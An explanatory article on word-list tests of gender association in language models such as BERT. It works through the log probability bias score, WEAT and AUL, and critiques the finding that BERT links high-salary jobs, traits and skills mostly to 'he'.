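# Measuring gender stereotypes in language models with lists of high-salary jobs, personality traits and skills

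## What does it mean to test a language model for gender stereotypes with lists of words?

A word-list test for gender stereotypes measures how strongly a language model links words such as "he" and "she" to each entry in a list. The entries may be job titles, personality adjectives, or skills that employers ask for. Researchers score each entry, then average the scores or count how many entries the model links more strongly to one gender. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of test on the model BERT and found that it linked 79% to 89% of the entries in each of their four lists more strongly to male words.

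### Predicting a missing word

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words based on nearby words. It learns these probabilities in training, when it predicts words in a very large body of text and is adjusted after each prediction. Many models predict each word only from the words before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with masked language modelling, where the model fills a gap using the words on both sides.

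Whether a language model is left-to-right or masked affects how it can be tested for gender stereotypes. In the sentence "___ is a programmer", a left-to-right model has to predict the first word before it reaches "programmer", so the job title cannot affect the prediction. A masked language model uses the whole sentence, so its probabilities for "he" and "she" can depend on the job.

BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example of a masked model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) picked 15% of the words and word fragments in each passage at random and trained the model to recover them. They replaced most of these with a blank, swapped one in ten for a random word, and left one in ten unchanged. At each chosen position, the model assigns a probability to each of the roughly 30,000 words and fragments in its vocabulary.

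The training text was English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and a collection of books (800 million words). Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, counted the pronouns in both. Wikipedia had 16.3 million sentences with "he", "him" or "his" and 4.8 million with "she", "her" or "hers". The books were closer to even, at 18.7 million and 13.5 million. A model trained on such text may therefore favour "he" in almost any blank, whatever the sentence is about.

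### Target, attribute and template

Kurita and colleagues begin with a template, a sentence with two slots: "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]". The target is a gendered word whose associations the researcher wants to know, such as "he" or "she", and the attribute is the word paired with it, such as "programmer". Filling both slots gives "he is a programmer" and "she is a programmer". The researcher then blanks out the pronoun and records the probability the model gives each target in the gap.

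Suppose a model fills a blank in a sentence about a programmer and gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 15% (invented figures). Part of that gap may arise because "he" is more common than "she" in general. The log probability bias score of Kurita and colleagues corrects for this by comparing each probability with that of the same pronoun when the job title is also blanked out.

An attribute set is a list of attributes meant to represent one idea. "Programmer" could belong to a set for well-paid jobs, with "surgeon" and "lawyer", or to a set for technical jobs, with "engineer" and "technician". The score for a set is meant to apply to the idea rather than to any single word. It does so only if the words on the list represent that idea and do not share some other feature that the model responds to.

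### From reaction times to word vectors

The paired lists come from psychology. *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the Implicit Association Test, which infers what people associate from how fast they sort words. In the first experiment, 32 students sorted words on a computer using a left key and a right key. In one version of the task, a student first sorts flower names to the left and insect names to the right, then pleasant words to the left and unpleasant words to the right. Next the two tasks alternate, so that flowers and pleasant words share a key. The student then practises sorting flowers and insects with the keys reversed, and in the last round insects share a key with pleasant words. People are slower in this last round, and the size of the slowdown is the measurement. The method was attractive because it might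 detect associations that people would rather not report or would sincerely deny. Later versions replaced the flowers and insects with male and female names, and the pleasant and unpleasant words with words about careers and families.

A language model has no reaction time to measure, but the models of the 2010s had a vector for each word, a list of numbers (often 300 of them) that works like a position in space. Words that occur in similar contexts have vectors that point in similar directions. Subtracting vectors also works up to a point. For example, "woman" minus "man" is roughly equal to "queen" minus "king".

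Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that the same arithmetic gives the pairing in their title. Their vectors came from Google News articles, which one might expect to be fairly careful about gender. The example became famous, though it is more extreme than most of their results. They generated 150 analogies from the pair "she" and "he" and had ten American crowdworkers judge each one. At least five workers saw a gender stereotype in 29 of the analogies, and at least five judged the pairing appropriate in 72, as with "queen" and "king".

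Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, a paper that *Science* published the next year, turned the Implicit Association Test itself into arithmetic on vectors. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) needs two sets of targets and two sets of attributes. In their test of careers and families, X is a set of eight male names, Y a set of eight female names, A a set of career words such as "salary" and "office", and B a set of family words such as "home" and "wedding". Each name w gets a score:

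$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

The cosine is a measure of similarity that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. So the score for "John" is the average similarity of "John" to the career words, minus its average similarity to the family words. A positive score puts "John" nearer to careers. The effect size then compares the two sets of names:

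$$d = \frac{m - f}{\sigma}$$

Here m is the average score of the male names in X, f is that of the female names in Y, and σ is the standard deviation of all sixteen scores. To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, the researchers split the sixteen names into two equal groups in other ways and count how often the gap is larger than the real one.

On vectors from a large crawl of the web, Caliskan and colleagues got an effect size, d, of 1.81 for careers and families. With sets of equal size, d cannot go above 2, so the male and female names hardly overlapped. An online version of the human test, with 38,797 people, had given 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues point out that the two effect sizes do not mean the same thing, because the "subjects" in their test are words, so the figures do not show that the vectors were more than twice as biased as the public. Dividing by the standard deviation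 also makes d reflect how cleanly the two groups separate, and a small difference in similarity can produce a large d if the scores within each group are close together. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also advises caution, citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

WEAT can also reverse the arrangement in Kurita's template. When Caliskan and colleagues explain the method, they put "programmer" and "nurse" among the targets and "man" and "woman" among the attributes.

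### When the vector changes with the sentence

In these older systems "programmer" has a single vector, but in BERT its vector depends on the sentence, so it differs between "she is a programmer" and "the programmer left early". To compute a cosine, researchers first have to choose a sentence to put the word in, and then choose between the word's vector and a vector for the whole sentence.

In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put the WEAT words into sentence templates that add as little meaning as possible, such as "This is ...", and compared the vectors for whole sentences. For careers and families, the older kind of vector gave an effect size of 1.74, BERT gave 0.08, and ELMo, another 2018 model, gave −0.38.

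Closely related tests disagreed, which makes it hard to take this as good news about the newer models. A model that links men with mathematics and women with the arts should link men with science in much the same way, yet BERT's p-value (the probability of so large a gap arising by chance) was 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science. The first GPT, OpenAI's left-to-right model of the same year, showed the reverse pattern, with 0.89 for mathematics and 0.0001 for science. May and colleagues suggested that the frames may carry more meaning in the model than they do for a human reader, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure of likeness between these vectors. They also warned that the test can detect bias but cannot show that there is none.

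The scores depend heavily on which vector is used. Tan and Celis used the vector of the name inside the sentence instead of the vector of the whole sentence, and for one version of BERT the career and family result changed from −0.74 to +0.67. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review that re-ran several of these methods, traced the strange ELMo results to a coding error that fetched vectors for characters instead of words. The error does not explain the BERT results, which differed only slightly in the re-run, and the review found that minor design decisions still changed the scores substantially.

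Kurita and colleagues responded by using the model's own word probabilities instead of vectors. On five of the WEAT comparisons, the vector method found no significant association in BERT, while their score found one every time. They concluded that their method was more sensitive. This assumes that BERT should share the associations people show, which is plausible for a model trained on what people write, but the experiment did not test it independently. When *Mind Your Bias* repeated the procedure, two of the five results were not significant, including the one for careers and families.

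All of these figures describe models from 2019 or earlier. They explain why the method was designed this way, but they don't show how strong any association is in 2026 models.

### What a list of jobs might measure

Suppose a model favours "he" for "programmer", even after a correction for how common "he" is. This preference could reflect several facts about the job: its pay, its occupational prestige, its gender composition, and people's beliefs about who does it or is suited to it. Occupational prestige is the social standing that people give a job, which researchers usually measure by asking survey respondents to rate occupations. Gender composition is the share of women and men among the people who do the job, and people's beliefs may or may not match it.

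The median full-time worker in the United States earned $1,204 a week in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median weekly earnings were $1,204 in 2025* (2026). Figures that the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) drew from the Bureau's data show that well-paid jobs can differ greatly in their gender composition.

| Occupation | Women's median weekly pay | Men's median weekly pay | Share of women |
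|---|---|---|---|
| Financial managers | $1,665 | $2,023 | 54.0% |
| Medical and health services managers | $1,539 | $1,992 | 77.2% |
| Human resources workers | $1,425 | $1,763 | 78.8% |
| Cashiers | $617 | $694 | 66.7% |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | $671 | $789 | 83.9% |

A model that matched each job to the gender that mostly does it would associate "she" with both health services managers and cleaners, even though women in the management job earn more than twice as much. If a model associates a list of well-paid jobs with men, the cause may be the pay, or the list may happen to include many jobs that men mostly do. Kurita and colleagues also used high salaries as a proxy for prestige, but a salary is not a measure of social standing.

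Gender composition and belief are harder to separate, because each influences the other. Caliskan and colleagues took 50 job words, including "programmer", and found a correlation of 0.90 between each word's association with female terms and the percentage of women in that job. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared their vectors with crowdworkers' judgements of which jobs were stereotypically male or female, and found a correlation of 0.51. These results don't show that vectors follow the labour market more closely than they follow opinion, because the two studies used different vectors, jobs and kinds of correlation coefficient, and neither analysed composition and belief together.

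Bolukbasi and colleagues define stereotypes as "biases that are widely held among a group of people", so they asked crowdworkers about the stereotypes of their culture rather than their own views. On this definition, a model's link between "he" and "programmer" matches a stereotype if many people think of programmers as men, even if most programmers are in fact men. Showing this requires evidence of what people think as well as a score from the model. Without that evidence, "association" is the more accurate word.

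An association between words also does not by itself harm anyone. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses word vectors to rank the web pages of computer science students. Two pages are identical except that one belongs to John and the other to Mary. Since the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, John's page ranks higher, and an employer may never scroll down to Mary's. This can happen only if an engineer builds the vectors into the ranking, no other part of the system cancels the effect, and somebody acts on the order of the results. May and colleagues caution that biases found with their test may not carry over to applications, and they suggest measuring bias in the application itself. Tests of bias in people have a similar limitation. Caliskan and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee (2016) in which participants' implicit bias, as measured by the Implicit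 Association Test, did not predict how cooperatively they behaved.

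## How is the association between a gender and a job title calculated?

The log probability bias score compares a masked language model's predictions for a hidden pronoun when the job title is visible and when it is also hidden. The score is positive if showing the title makes "he" more likely relative to "she", and negative if it makes "he" less likely relative to "she".

### The four steps

Kurita and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, in the version that ignores capital letters. With the template "[TARGET] is a [ATTRIBUTE]" and the title "manager", their procedure runs as follows:

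1. Hide the pronoun and keep the title: "___ is a manager". Read off the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank.
2. Hide the title as well: "___ is a ___". Read off the figures for "he" and "she" in the first blank and ignore the second. These are the baseline probabilities.
3. Divide each pronoun's probability from step 1 by its baseline probability, and take the natural logarithm.
4. Subtract the result for "she" from the result for "he".

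As a formula, where a is the job title, P(he | a) is the probability of "he" with the title visible and P(he) is its baseline:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid a)}{P(\text{he})} - \log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid a)}{P(\text{she})}$$

The logarithm puts doubling and halving at equal distances from zero, at +0.69 and −0.69.

Suppose the baseline probability is 0.40 for "he" and 0.20 for "she" (all figures in the worked examples are invented). With "manager" visible, the model gives "he" a probability of 0.60 and "she" 0.15. These are 1.5 and 0.75 times their baselines, and the logarithms of those ratios are 0.405 and −0.288. The score is the first logarithm minus the second, or about +0.69.

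When "nurse" is visible, the model assigns a probability of 0.45 to "he" and 0.30 to "she", both higher than when the noun is hidden. Both can rise because words such as "it" and "this" are plausible before an unknown noun but not before "nurse", which leaves more probability for "he" and "she". The probability of "he" has grown by a factor of 1.125 (logarithm 0.118) and that of "she" by 1.5 (logarithm 0.405), so the score is about −0.29. "Nurse" therefore counts as female-leaning, although the model still assigns "he" a higher probability than "she" in that sentence.

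Rearranging the formula makes this easier to see:

$$\text{score}(a) = \log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid a)}{P(\text{she}\mid a)} - \log\frac{P(\text{he})}{P(\text{she})}$$

The first term is the log odds of "he" to "she" with the title visible, and the second is the same log odds with the title hidden.

| Sentence | "he" | "she" | Odds of "he" to "she" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title hidden | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2.0 | – |
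| "manager" visible | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.0 | +0.69 |
| "nurse" visible | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 | −0.29 |

"Manager" doubles the odds and "nurse" cuts them by a quarter.

*FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) still includes the score in a Python package of fairness measures, with "engineer", "nurse" and "doctor" as example attributes. *Guilt by Association* (2026) uses a measure of the same form but subtracts male from female, so a positive figure means a shift towards female words. It also uses a control prompt instead of hiding the job title, and adds up the probabilities of several words for each gender ("She", "she", "Female" and "female", and their male counterparts).

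A single subtraction can compare only two groups. For more than two, *Mitigating Language-Dependent Ethnic Bias in BERT* (Ahn and Oh, 2021) computes the logarithm from step 3 for each group and then takes the variance across groups. With only two groups, the variance is a quarter of the squared difference between their logarithms, so it reflects the size of the gap but not which group has the higher value.

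### What the baseline does to a list

According to the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), the baseline correction leaves only the bias due to the attribute. This is correct but incomplete, because the attribute's effect is measured relative to the baseline and so depends on which baseline is used.

For one-word titles in a single template, the baseline is the same for every title. In the example, subtracting the baseline takes log 2 off each title's log odds. This doesn't change the order of the titles, so "manager" would lean more male than "nurse" with any baseline. But it does change which titles score above zero, and therefore the male-leaning share, which is the percentage of titles in a list with a positive score. Without the correction, both titles would count as male-leaning. They would also both count as male-leaning if the baseline odds were 1.4 instead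 of 2, because "nurse" would then score +0.07.

If a model's predictions were all consistent with each other, its baseline would be an average. The probability of "he" before an unknown word would equal its probability before each possible word, weighted by how likely that word is to fill the second blank. Dividing both sides by the baseline gives:

$$\sum_a P(a)\,\frac{P(\text{he}\mid a)}{P(\text{he})} = 1$$

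Here P(*a*) is the probability that *a* fills the second blank, and the sum is over everything that could fill it. The same holds for "she". So a word that raises the probability of "he" above its baseline must be offset by others that lower it.

Suppose that words with half the total probability all behave like "manager", with 0.60 for "he" and 0.15 for "she". The baseline is 0.40 for "he" and 0.20 for "she", so the other half must average 0.20 for "he" and 0.25 for "she". If every word in that half has those values, each scores −0.92. A researcher testing this model would then find that 100% of the words lean male on a list drawn from the first half, and 0% on a list drawn from the second.

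Even a list of every possible word could lean heavily male, because the male-leaning share counts rare and common words equally. Suppose 99 male-leaning job titles share half of the probability and the single word "friend" has the other half. Then 99% of the words lean male, but the ratios, weighted by probability, still average exactly 1. A high male-leaning share therefore describes the list relative to the baseline and does not show that the model leans male overall, which depends on the uncorrected odds.

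The baseline can include words that are not jobs. "___ is a ___" could become "it is a problem" or "she is a friend". For job titles, Kurita and colleagues used "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", without the article, so the second blank could just as easily hold an adjective. A positive score for "manager" means that the word favours "he" more than the usual contents of that blank do, rather than comparing it with other jobs.

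The baseline for comparing "he" with "she" depends on the sentence used. In *Using Natural Sentences for Understanding Biases in Language Models*, Alnegheimish, Guo and Sun (2022) tested GPT-2, a left-to-right model, with templates that put the job before the pronoun, such as "The metalsmith said that". Averaged over hundreds of professions, the odds of "he" to "she" ranged from about 1.5 to 4.0 depending on the template. They also tested sentences with the profession replaced by "person" or removed entirely. In the large version of GPT-2, the average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" was 0.175 with the profession, 0.131 with "person" and 0.059 with the slot left empty. The professions therefore add 0.044 to the gap if "person" is the baseline and 0.116 if the empty slot is, and it is not obvious which of the two is neutral.

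The baseline can also be unstable when it comes from a single template. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, compared five training runs of BERT that differed only in their random seed. They used 923 professions and the same calculation without the logarithm, so the neutral value was 1 instead of 0. They measured how much each profession's score fluctuated late in training, when the model was no longer improving much. The pattern of these fluctuations differed clearly between runs when the calculation included the baseline, but most of the difference disappeared when it was left out. Tang and Jiang attribute this to the high variance of a baseline taken from one template, and they warn against relying on it too much. Leaving out the baseline did not make the scores reliable, though, because individual professions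 still got considerably different scores in different runs, with correlations of around 0.60 with or without the baseline.

### BERT's predictions need not agree

The argument about averages assumed a consistent model. If BERT were consistent, there would also be a simpler way to read the score. By Bayes' rule, the factor by which "manager" raises the probability of "he" equals the factor by which "he" raises the probability of "manager". The score can then be written with the pronoun visible and the title hidden:

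$$\text{score}(a) = \log\frac{P(a\mid\text{he})}{P(a\mid\text{she})}$$

The score requires no baseline. A score of +0.69 for "manager" would mean that the model gives "manager" twice the probability in "he is a ___" that it does in "she is a ___".

BERT's training doesn't guarantee that the two calculations agree. BERT learns to fill each blank separately, so its predictions may not all fit a single set of sentence probabilities. Young, Chen and You (2023) show this in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* by counting how many numbers can vary freely. A language with two words and two-word sentences has four possible sentences. Their probabilities add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. But a masked model has four numbers that can vary freely: the probability of one of the words in the first position given each possible second word, and its probability in the second position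 given each possible first word. A left-to-right model has only three, so its predictions can't contradict each other.

*Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) gives an example in which the second word almost determines the first, but the first has no influence on the second. Similarly, a model could strongly favour "he" before "manager" but give every job the same probability after "he is a" as after "she is a". The score of Kurita and colleagues would show a large bias in this model, while the reversed calculation would show none.

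Young and colleagues measured the size of these inconsistencies in RoBERTa, a later model with BERT's architecture and better training. They built 7,431 sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", and placed each pair in a set in the same surrounding sentence. Eight predictions about each set are related by the rules of probability, so any seven determine the eighth. On average, the eighth value calculated this way differed from the model's own by about 0.8 in log probability, which means that one probability was more than double the other.

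An error of 0.8 in a bias score would be enough to turn "manager" from male-leaning to female-leaning. That figure does not apply directly to bias scores, because each of these comparisons accumulates the errors of eight predictions about arbitrary words, while a bias score combines only four predictions, all about pronouns. Somewhat reassuringly, *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) found similar gender patterns in BERT when it hid the pronoun in some sentences and the occupation in others. It recommends hiding the occupation because this tests more directly how a gendered context affects the model's output.

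### Job titles of several tokens

So far each job title has filled one blank. BERT's vocabulary is made up of words and word fragments called tokens, and many job titles need several. "He" and "she" are single tokens, so step 1 works for a title of any length, but in step 2 the researcher has to decide how many blanks should replace the title. Kurita and colleagues show a single blank and do not explain how they handled longer titles, although official job titles often contain several words.

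Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020), in *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, use one blank per token, so their baseline sentence for "My son is a medical records technician" is "My ___ is a ___ ___ ___". They also shortened official occupation names, for example from "Bookkeeping, accounting, and auditing clerks" to "bookkeeper", partly so that more of them would be in BERT's vocabulary.

Using one blank per token keeps the two sentences the same length, but the baseline then varies with the number of tokens in the title. Three blanks indicate a longer phrase, which may change the probabilities the model gives each pronoun. Suppose the baseline odds of "he" to "she" are 2 with one blank and 1.5 with three, and a three-token title has odds of 1.8. The title scores +0.18 against the three-blank baseline but −0.11 against the one-blank baseline. In a list that mixes short and long titles, a score of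 zero therefore corresponds to different odds for different titles. The share of titles that lean male then depends partly on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits them.

Shortening a job title may slightly change its meaning. For example, "bookkeeper" and "auditing clerk" could have different associations with gender.

Words for groups can also be split into pieces, which matters more for names and nationalities than for pronouns. Ahn and Oh give each piece its own blank and multiply the probabilities.

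### The check against the WEAT lists

Kurita and colleagues checked their score on five of the WEAT comparisons. They used a few common words instead of the WEAT names, because many of the targets made the templates ungrammatical and got very low probabilities. For the three gender comparisons, these words were "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women", in sentences such as "[TARGET] likes [ATTRIBUTE]". They then calculated an average bias score for each attribute. The effect size for careers and families is the average score of the career words minus that of the family words, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all these words.

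| Comparison | Effect size in BERT, WEAT on vectors | Effect size in BERT, log probability bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Male and female, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Male and female, mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Male and female, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96 |

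Only the results for the log probability bias score were significant, all five at p < 0.01. However, the effect sizes in the two columns do not differ much, and in the comparison of European Americans and African Americans, the larger effect was not significant.

Part of the explanation is that the two tests shuffle different words. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024) point out in *The BIAS Detection Framework* that WEAT's significance test regroups the targets, while Kurita and colleagues regroup the attributes. Kurita and colleagues also take the standard deviation over attributes instead of targets, so the effect sizes are on different scales. Only five of the African American names were in BERT's vocabulary, which left five names on each side. Ten names can be split into two equal groups in 252 ways, and p falls below 0.01 only if at most two of these splits score higher than the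 real one. A test with so few words will miss many associations. The result is good evidence that BERT's word probabilities contain these associations, but weaker evidence that the new score is the more sensitive measure.

The check also doesn't test the baseline. An effect size compares one set of attributes with another, such as career words with family words. If every word fills a single blank, subtracting the baseline changes every score by the same amount. The baseline therefore cancels out of the difference between the two averages and doesn't affect the standard deviation, so Kurita and colleagues would have got the same effect sizes without it. But for their lists of jobs, traits and skills, they counted how many scores were above zero, and that count does depend on the baseline.

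### Should the words be hidden at all?

Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Unmasking the Mask*, object to hiding words at all. A model used to classify a text, for instance, normally gets the whole text, so its behaviour with blanks may not be relevant. Hiding a word also removes information that the model needs. Several words may fit the blank equally well, and common words have an advantage over rare ones regardless of the sentence.

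Their alternative, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), gives the model the complete sentence and asks it to predict every token in it:

$$\text{AUL}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{|S|} \log P(w_i \mid S)$$

S is the sentence, |S| is its number of tokens, and w_i is the token at position i. To test a job title, one would check whether "he is a manager" or "she is a manager" scores higher. There are no blanks to count, so long titles need no special treatment. A second version, AULA, gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others.

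Although the word to be predicted is in the input, the model has to reconstruct it from its internal representation of the sentence, and does not always succeed. BERT recovered 83% of the tokens in one set of sentences. This fell to 70% when Kaneko and Bollegala shuffled the words of each sentence, so BERT was not just copying its input.

Kaneko and Bollegala compared AUL with two scores that hide, or mask, words. They used CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two collections of sentences that crowdworkers wrote to express stereotypes. CrowS-Pairs sentences come in pairs that differ mainly in the group they mention. An unbiased model should score the more stereotypical sentence higher in 50% of pairs. BERT did so in 58.6% of pairs with the masking score designed for CrowS-Pairs and in 52.9% with AUL. Kaneko and Bollegala conclude that masking exaggerates bias.

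Kaneko and Bollegala's comparison with human judgement is more informative, because a lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Six people had judged whether each pair expressed a bias, and the comparison measured how well each score separated the pairs that most of the six called biased from the rest. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the results were 0.57 and 0.45 for the two masking scores, 0.68 for AUL and 0.71 for AULA.

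They did not test the log probability bias score, and some of their objections apply to it less than to the scores they did test. In one experiment they hid every word of each sentence, which left the model with almost no information except how common words are. RoBERTa then preferred the stereotypical sentence in 65% of the pairs about advantaged groups, whose words are more frequent in the training text, and in only 37% of the pairs about disadvantaged groups. The baseline in Kurita and colleagues' score is meant to remove this kind of general preference. Their score also compares only "he" and "she", so it matters little that many other words could fill the blank.

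The objection that models normally read whole sentences applies to the log probability bias score, but AUL has no baseline. When it compares "he is a manager" with "she is a manager", the pronoun is one of the tokens the model has to predict, so a general preference for "he" could still affect the result.

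## What did the test with high-salary jobs, traits and skills find in BERT?

Kurita and colleagues found that BERT linked 88.5% of the entries in their high-salary job list more strongly to "he" than to "she". The shares were 80.0% for positive personality adjectives, 78.9% for negative ones and 84.0% for technology skills. All four lists leaned male, but the test had no list of low-paid jobs, so it is unclear whether high pay has anything to do with the male lean in the job list.

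### The employment test

Many employers use automated systems to filter job applications. Earlier research had found that these filters are biased when the model behind them strongly associates gender with certain professions, so Kurita and colleagues looked for such associations in BERT.

The job titles came from Montgomery County, Maryland, which publishes its employees' salaries. The test used the 1,000 highest-paid of 6,882 salary records "as a proxy for high-paying and prestigious jobs". The traits came from a website that lists personality traits, and the skills came from O*NET, a US government database of occupations.

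| Attribute set | Entries | Template | Male-leaning share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-salary job titles | 1,000 | [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] | 88.5% |
| Positive traits | 234 | [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] | 80.0% |
| Negative traits | 292 | [TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE] | 78.9% |
| Technology skills | 17,649 | [TARGET] can do [ATTRIBUTE] | 84.0% |

The targets were "he" and "she", and an entry counts as male-leaning if its log probability bias score is positive.

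Kurita and colleagues word their conclusion strongly: "The results prove that BERT expresses strong preferences for male pronouns". They add that this raises concerns about using BERT for tasks such as résumé filtering.

These figures are very unlikely to be due to chance. If each positive adjective were equally likely to lean male or female, the male share would typically fall within about 3 points of 50%, but it was 80%. However, an unbiased model would not necessarily produce 50%, because the share depends on the baseline. It's also unclear what the four lists have in common that makes them lean male.

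### No list of low-paid jobs

Attributing the 88.5% to salary would require knowing what share of lower-paid job titles also leaned male. If that share were also 88.5%, salary would make no visible difference, but if it were only 50%, salary or something associated with it probably would make a difference. The published result is compatible with both cases.

Kurita and colleagues could easily have made this comparison by putting the 1,000 lowest-paid of the salary file's other 5,882 records through the same template. Elsewhere in the paper they compare paired lists, such as career words and family words.

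The adjectives are the test's closest thing to a control because they share a template with the job titles. The titles leaned male 8.5 percentage points more often than the positive adjectives did. But job titles are nouns, name occupations, and often consist of several tokens. Any of these differences could explain the gap, so it is little evidence that BERT treats well-paid jobs differently from badly paid ones.

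A more useful comparison is between the two lists of adjectives, whose shares differ by just 1.1 points, or about three adjectives. If BERT associated men with good qualities and women with bad ones, the positive list should lean male and the negative list female. The simplest explanation for the similar shares is that almost any word in the second slot raises the odds of "he" to "she" compared with leaving that slot blank. This general male offset would push all four lists in the same direction, whatever words were on them.

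A similar pattern appears even when a sentence names no occupation. De Vassimon Manela, Errington and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotype and Skew*, tested BERT on WinoBias, a collection of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, such as "The doctor called the receptionist and told her to cancel the appointment". They hid the pronoun and checked whether BERT gave the male or the female one a higher probability. In one experiment they replaced every occupation with "person" and sorted the sentences by whether they showed the person the pronoun referred to as competent, incompetent or neither. The male pronoun had the higher probability in 84.0% of the sentences about competent people, 84.4% of those about incompetent people and 88.3% of the neutral ones.

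These percentages are close to those in the employment test, but that may be a coincidence, because de Vassimon Manela and colleagues used raw probabilities here, with no baseline correction. Still, in both experiments BERT leaned male about equally for favourable and unfavourable descriptions.

### Jobs grouped by who does them

A year after the employment test, Bartl and colleagues applied the same score to the same version of BERT, but with groups of jobs they could compare. From 2019 US labour statistics, they took the 20 occupations with the highest share of women (88.3% to 98.7%), the 20 with the lowest (0.7% to 3.3%) and 20 close to even (48.5% to 53.3%). They put each occupation into five templates, including "[TARGET] works as a [ATTRIBUTE]" and "[TARGET] wants to become a [ATTRIBUTE]". Filling the target with nine male and nine female expressions, such as "my son" and "my mother",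 gave 5,400 sentences.

| Occupations | Male words, change from baseline | Female words, change from baseline | Mean score (male minus female) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | +0.16 | −0.83 | +0.99 |
| Mostly women | −0.68 | +0.50 | −1.18 |
| Balanced | +0.05 | −0.35 | +0.40 |

The scores measure changes in log probability. A score of +0.99 means that showing the job multiplies the odds of a male word to a female word by about 2.7, and a score of −1.18 means that it cuts them to less than a third. For the balanced jobs, the odds are multiplied by about 1.5.

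A general male offset would add the same amount to every group, so it can't explain the difference of 2.17 between the mostly male and mostly female jobs. BERT's predictions must also depend on the particular job. The baseline also largely cancels out of this difference. The salary list alone can't show how much of the 88.5% comes from the jobs and how much from an offset.

The balanced jobs score +0.40, much closer to the mostly male jobs than to the mostly female ones. If scores varied linearly with gender composition, the balanced jobs would score about −0.10, midway between the other two groups. Bartl and colleagues conclude that our culture sees the default worker as male unless women typically do the job. They consider this harmful in itself because it makes the women in these occupations less visible.

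The effect varied a good deal between jobs. "Crossing guard", "medical scientist" and "lifeguard" made male words more likely, while "electrical assembler" and "director of religious activities" made them less likely. Bartl and colleagues suggest that the last two may simply be rare in BERT's training text. Some mostly female jobs, such as "paralegal" and "dental hygienist", had little effect on the likelihood of male or female words, unlike "nurse" and "secretary".

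The results held up fairly well in a later reanalysis. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan, 2025) used a statistical model that accounts for differences between templates and between job titles, and gives more weight to sentences that BERT predicts well. The scores were 1.00 for mostly male jobs, −0.83 for mostly female jobs and 0.41 for balanced ones. The gender of the target explained 50% of the variation in scores for the mostly male jobs but only 13% for the balanced jobs, so the lean in the balanced group is real but modest.

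Shrestha and colleagues also reanalysed 104 gender-neutral nouns from a 2022 study by Limisiewicz and Mareček. The nouns include jobs, such as "chef" and "programmer", and other words for people, such as "customer", "patient" and "victim". The average score for all 104 was 0.40, almost the same as for the balanced jobs. This makes the explanation about a default worker less convincing. BERT may favour male words for people in general, or the score may shift towards male words whenever a noun replaces the blank. The match could also be a coincidence, since the study of nouns used different templates and a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters.

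A list of well-paid jobs could lean male without any effect of pay, simply because more of its jobs are mostly male. Suppose that 60% of the jobs on such a list are mostly male, 30% balanced and 10% mostly female (invented figures), and that each job has the mean score Bartl's team found for its group. The list would average about +0.60. A list of low-paid jobs split 30%, 30% and 40% would average about −0.06.

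So even a low-salary list would not have been enough to show an effect of pay. Researchers would need to compare well-paid and badly paid jobs with similar shares of women. They could work out those shares from OpenML's *employee_salaries* (2019), a copy of Montgomery County's file for 2016, which gives each employee's gender, job title and salary.

### What the male-leaning share leaves out

The male-leaning share is the same whether entries lean male slightly or strongly. A score of +0.01 raises the odds of "he" to "she" by 1%, and a score of +2 makes them more than seven times as high, but each counts as one male-leaning entry. Kurita and colleagues don't report the average or spread of the scores for any of the four lists.

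If the scores in a list follow a bell curve, the share depends only on the ratio of the mean μ to the standard deviation σ:

$$\text{male-leaning share} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A share of 88.5% means μ is 1.2 times σ. The average score could be 0.12 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a typical job title raises the odds of "he" by about 13%. It could also be 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical job title more than triples the odds.

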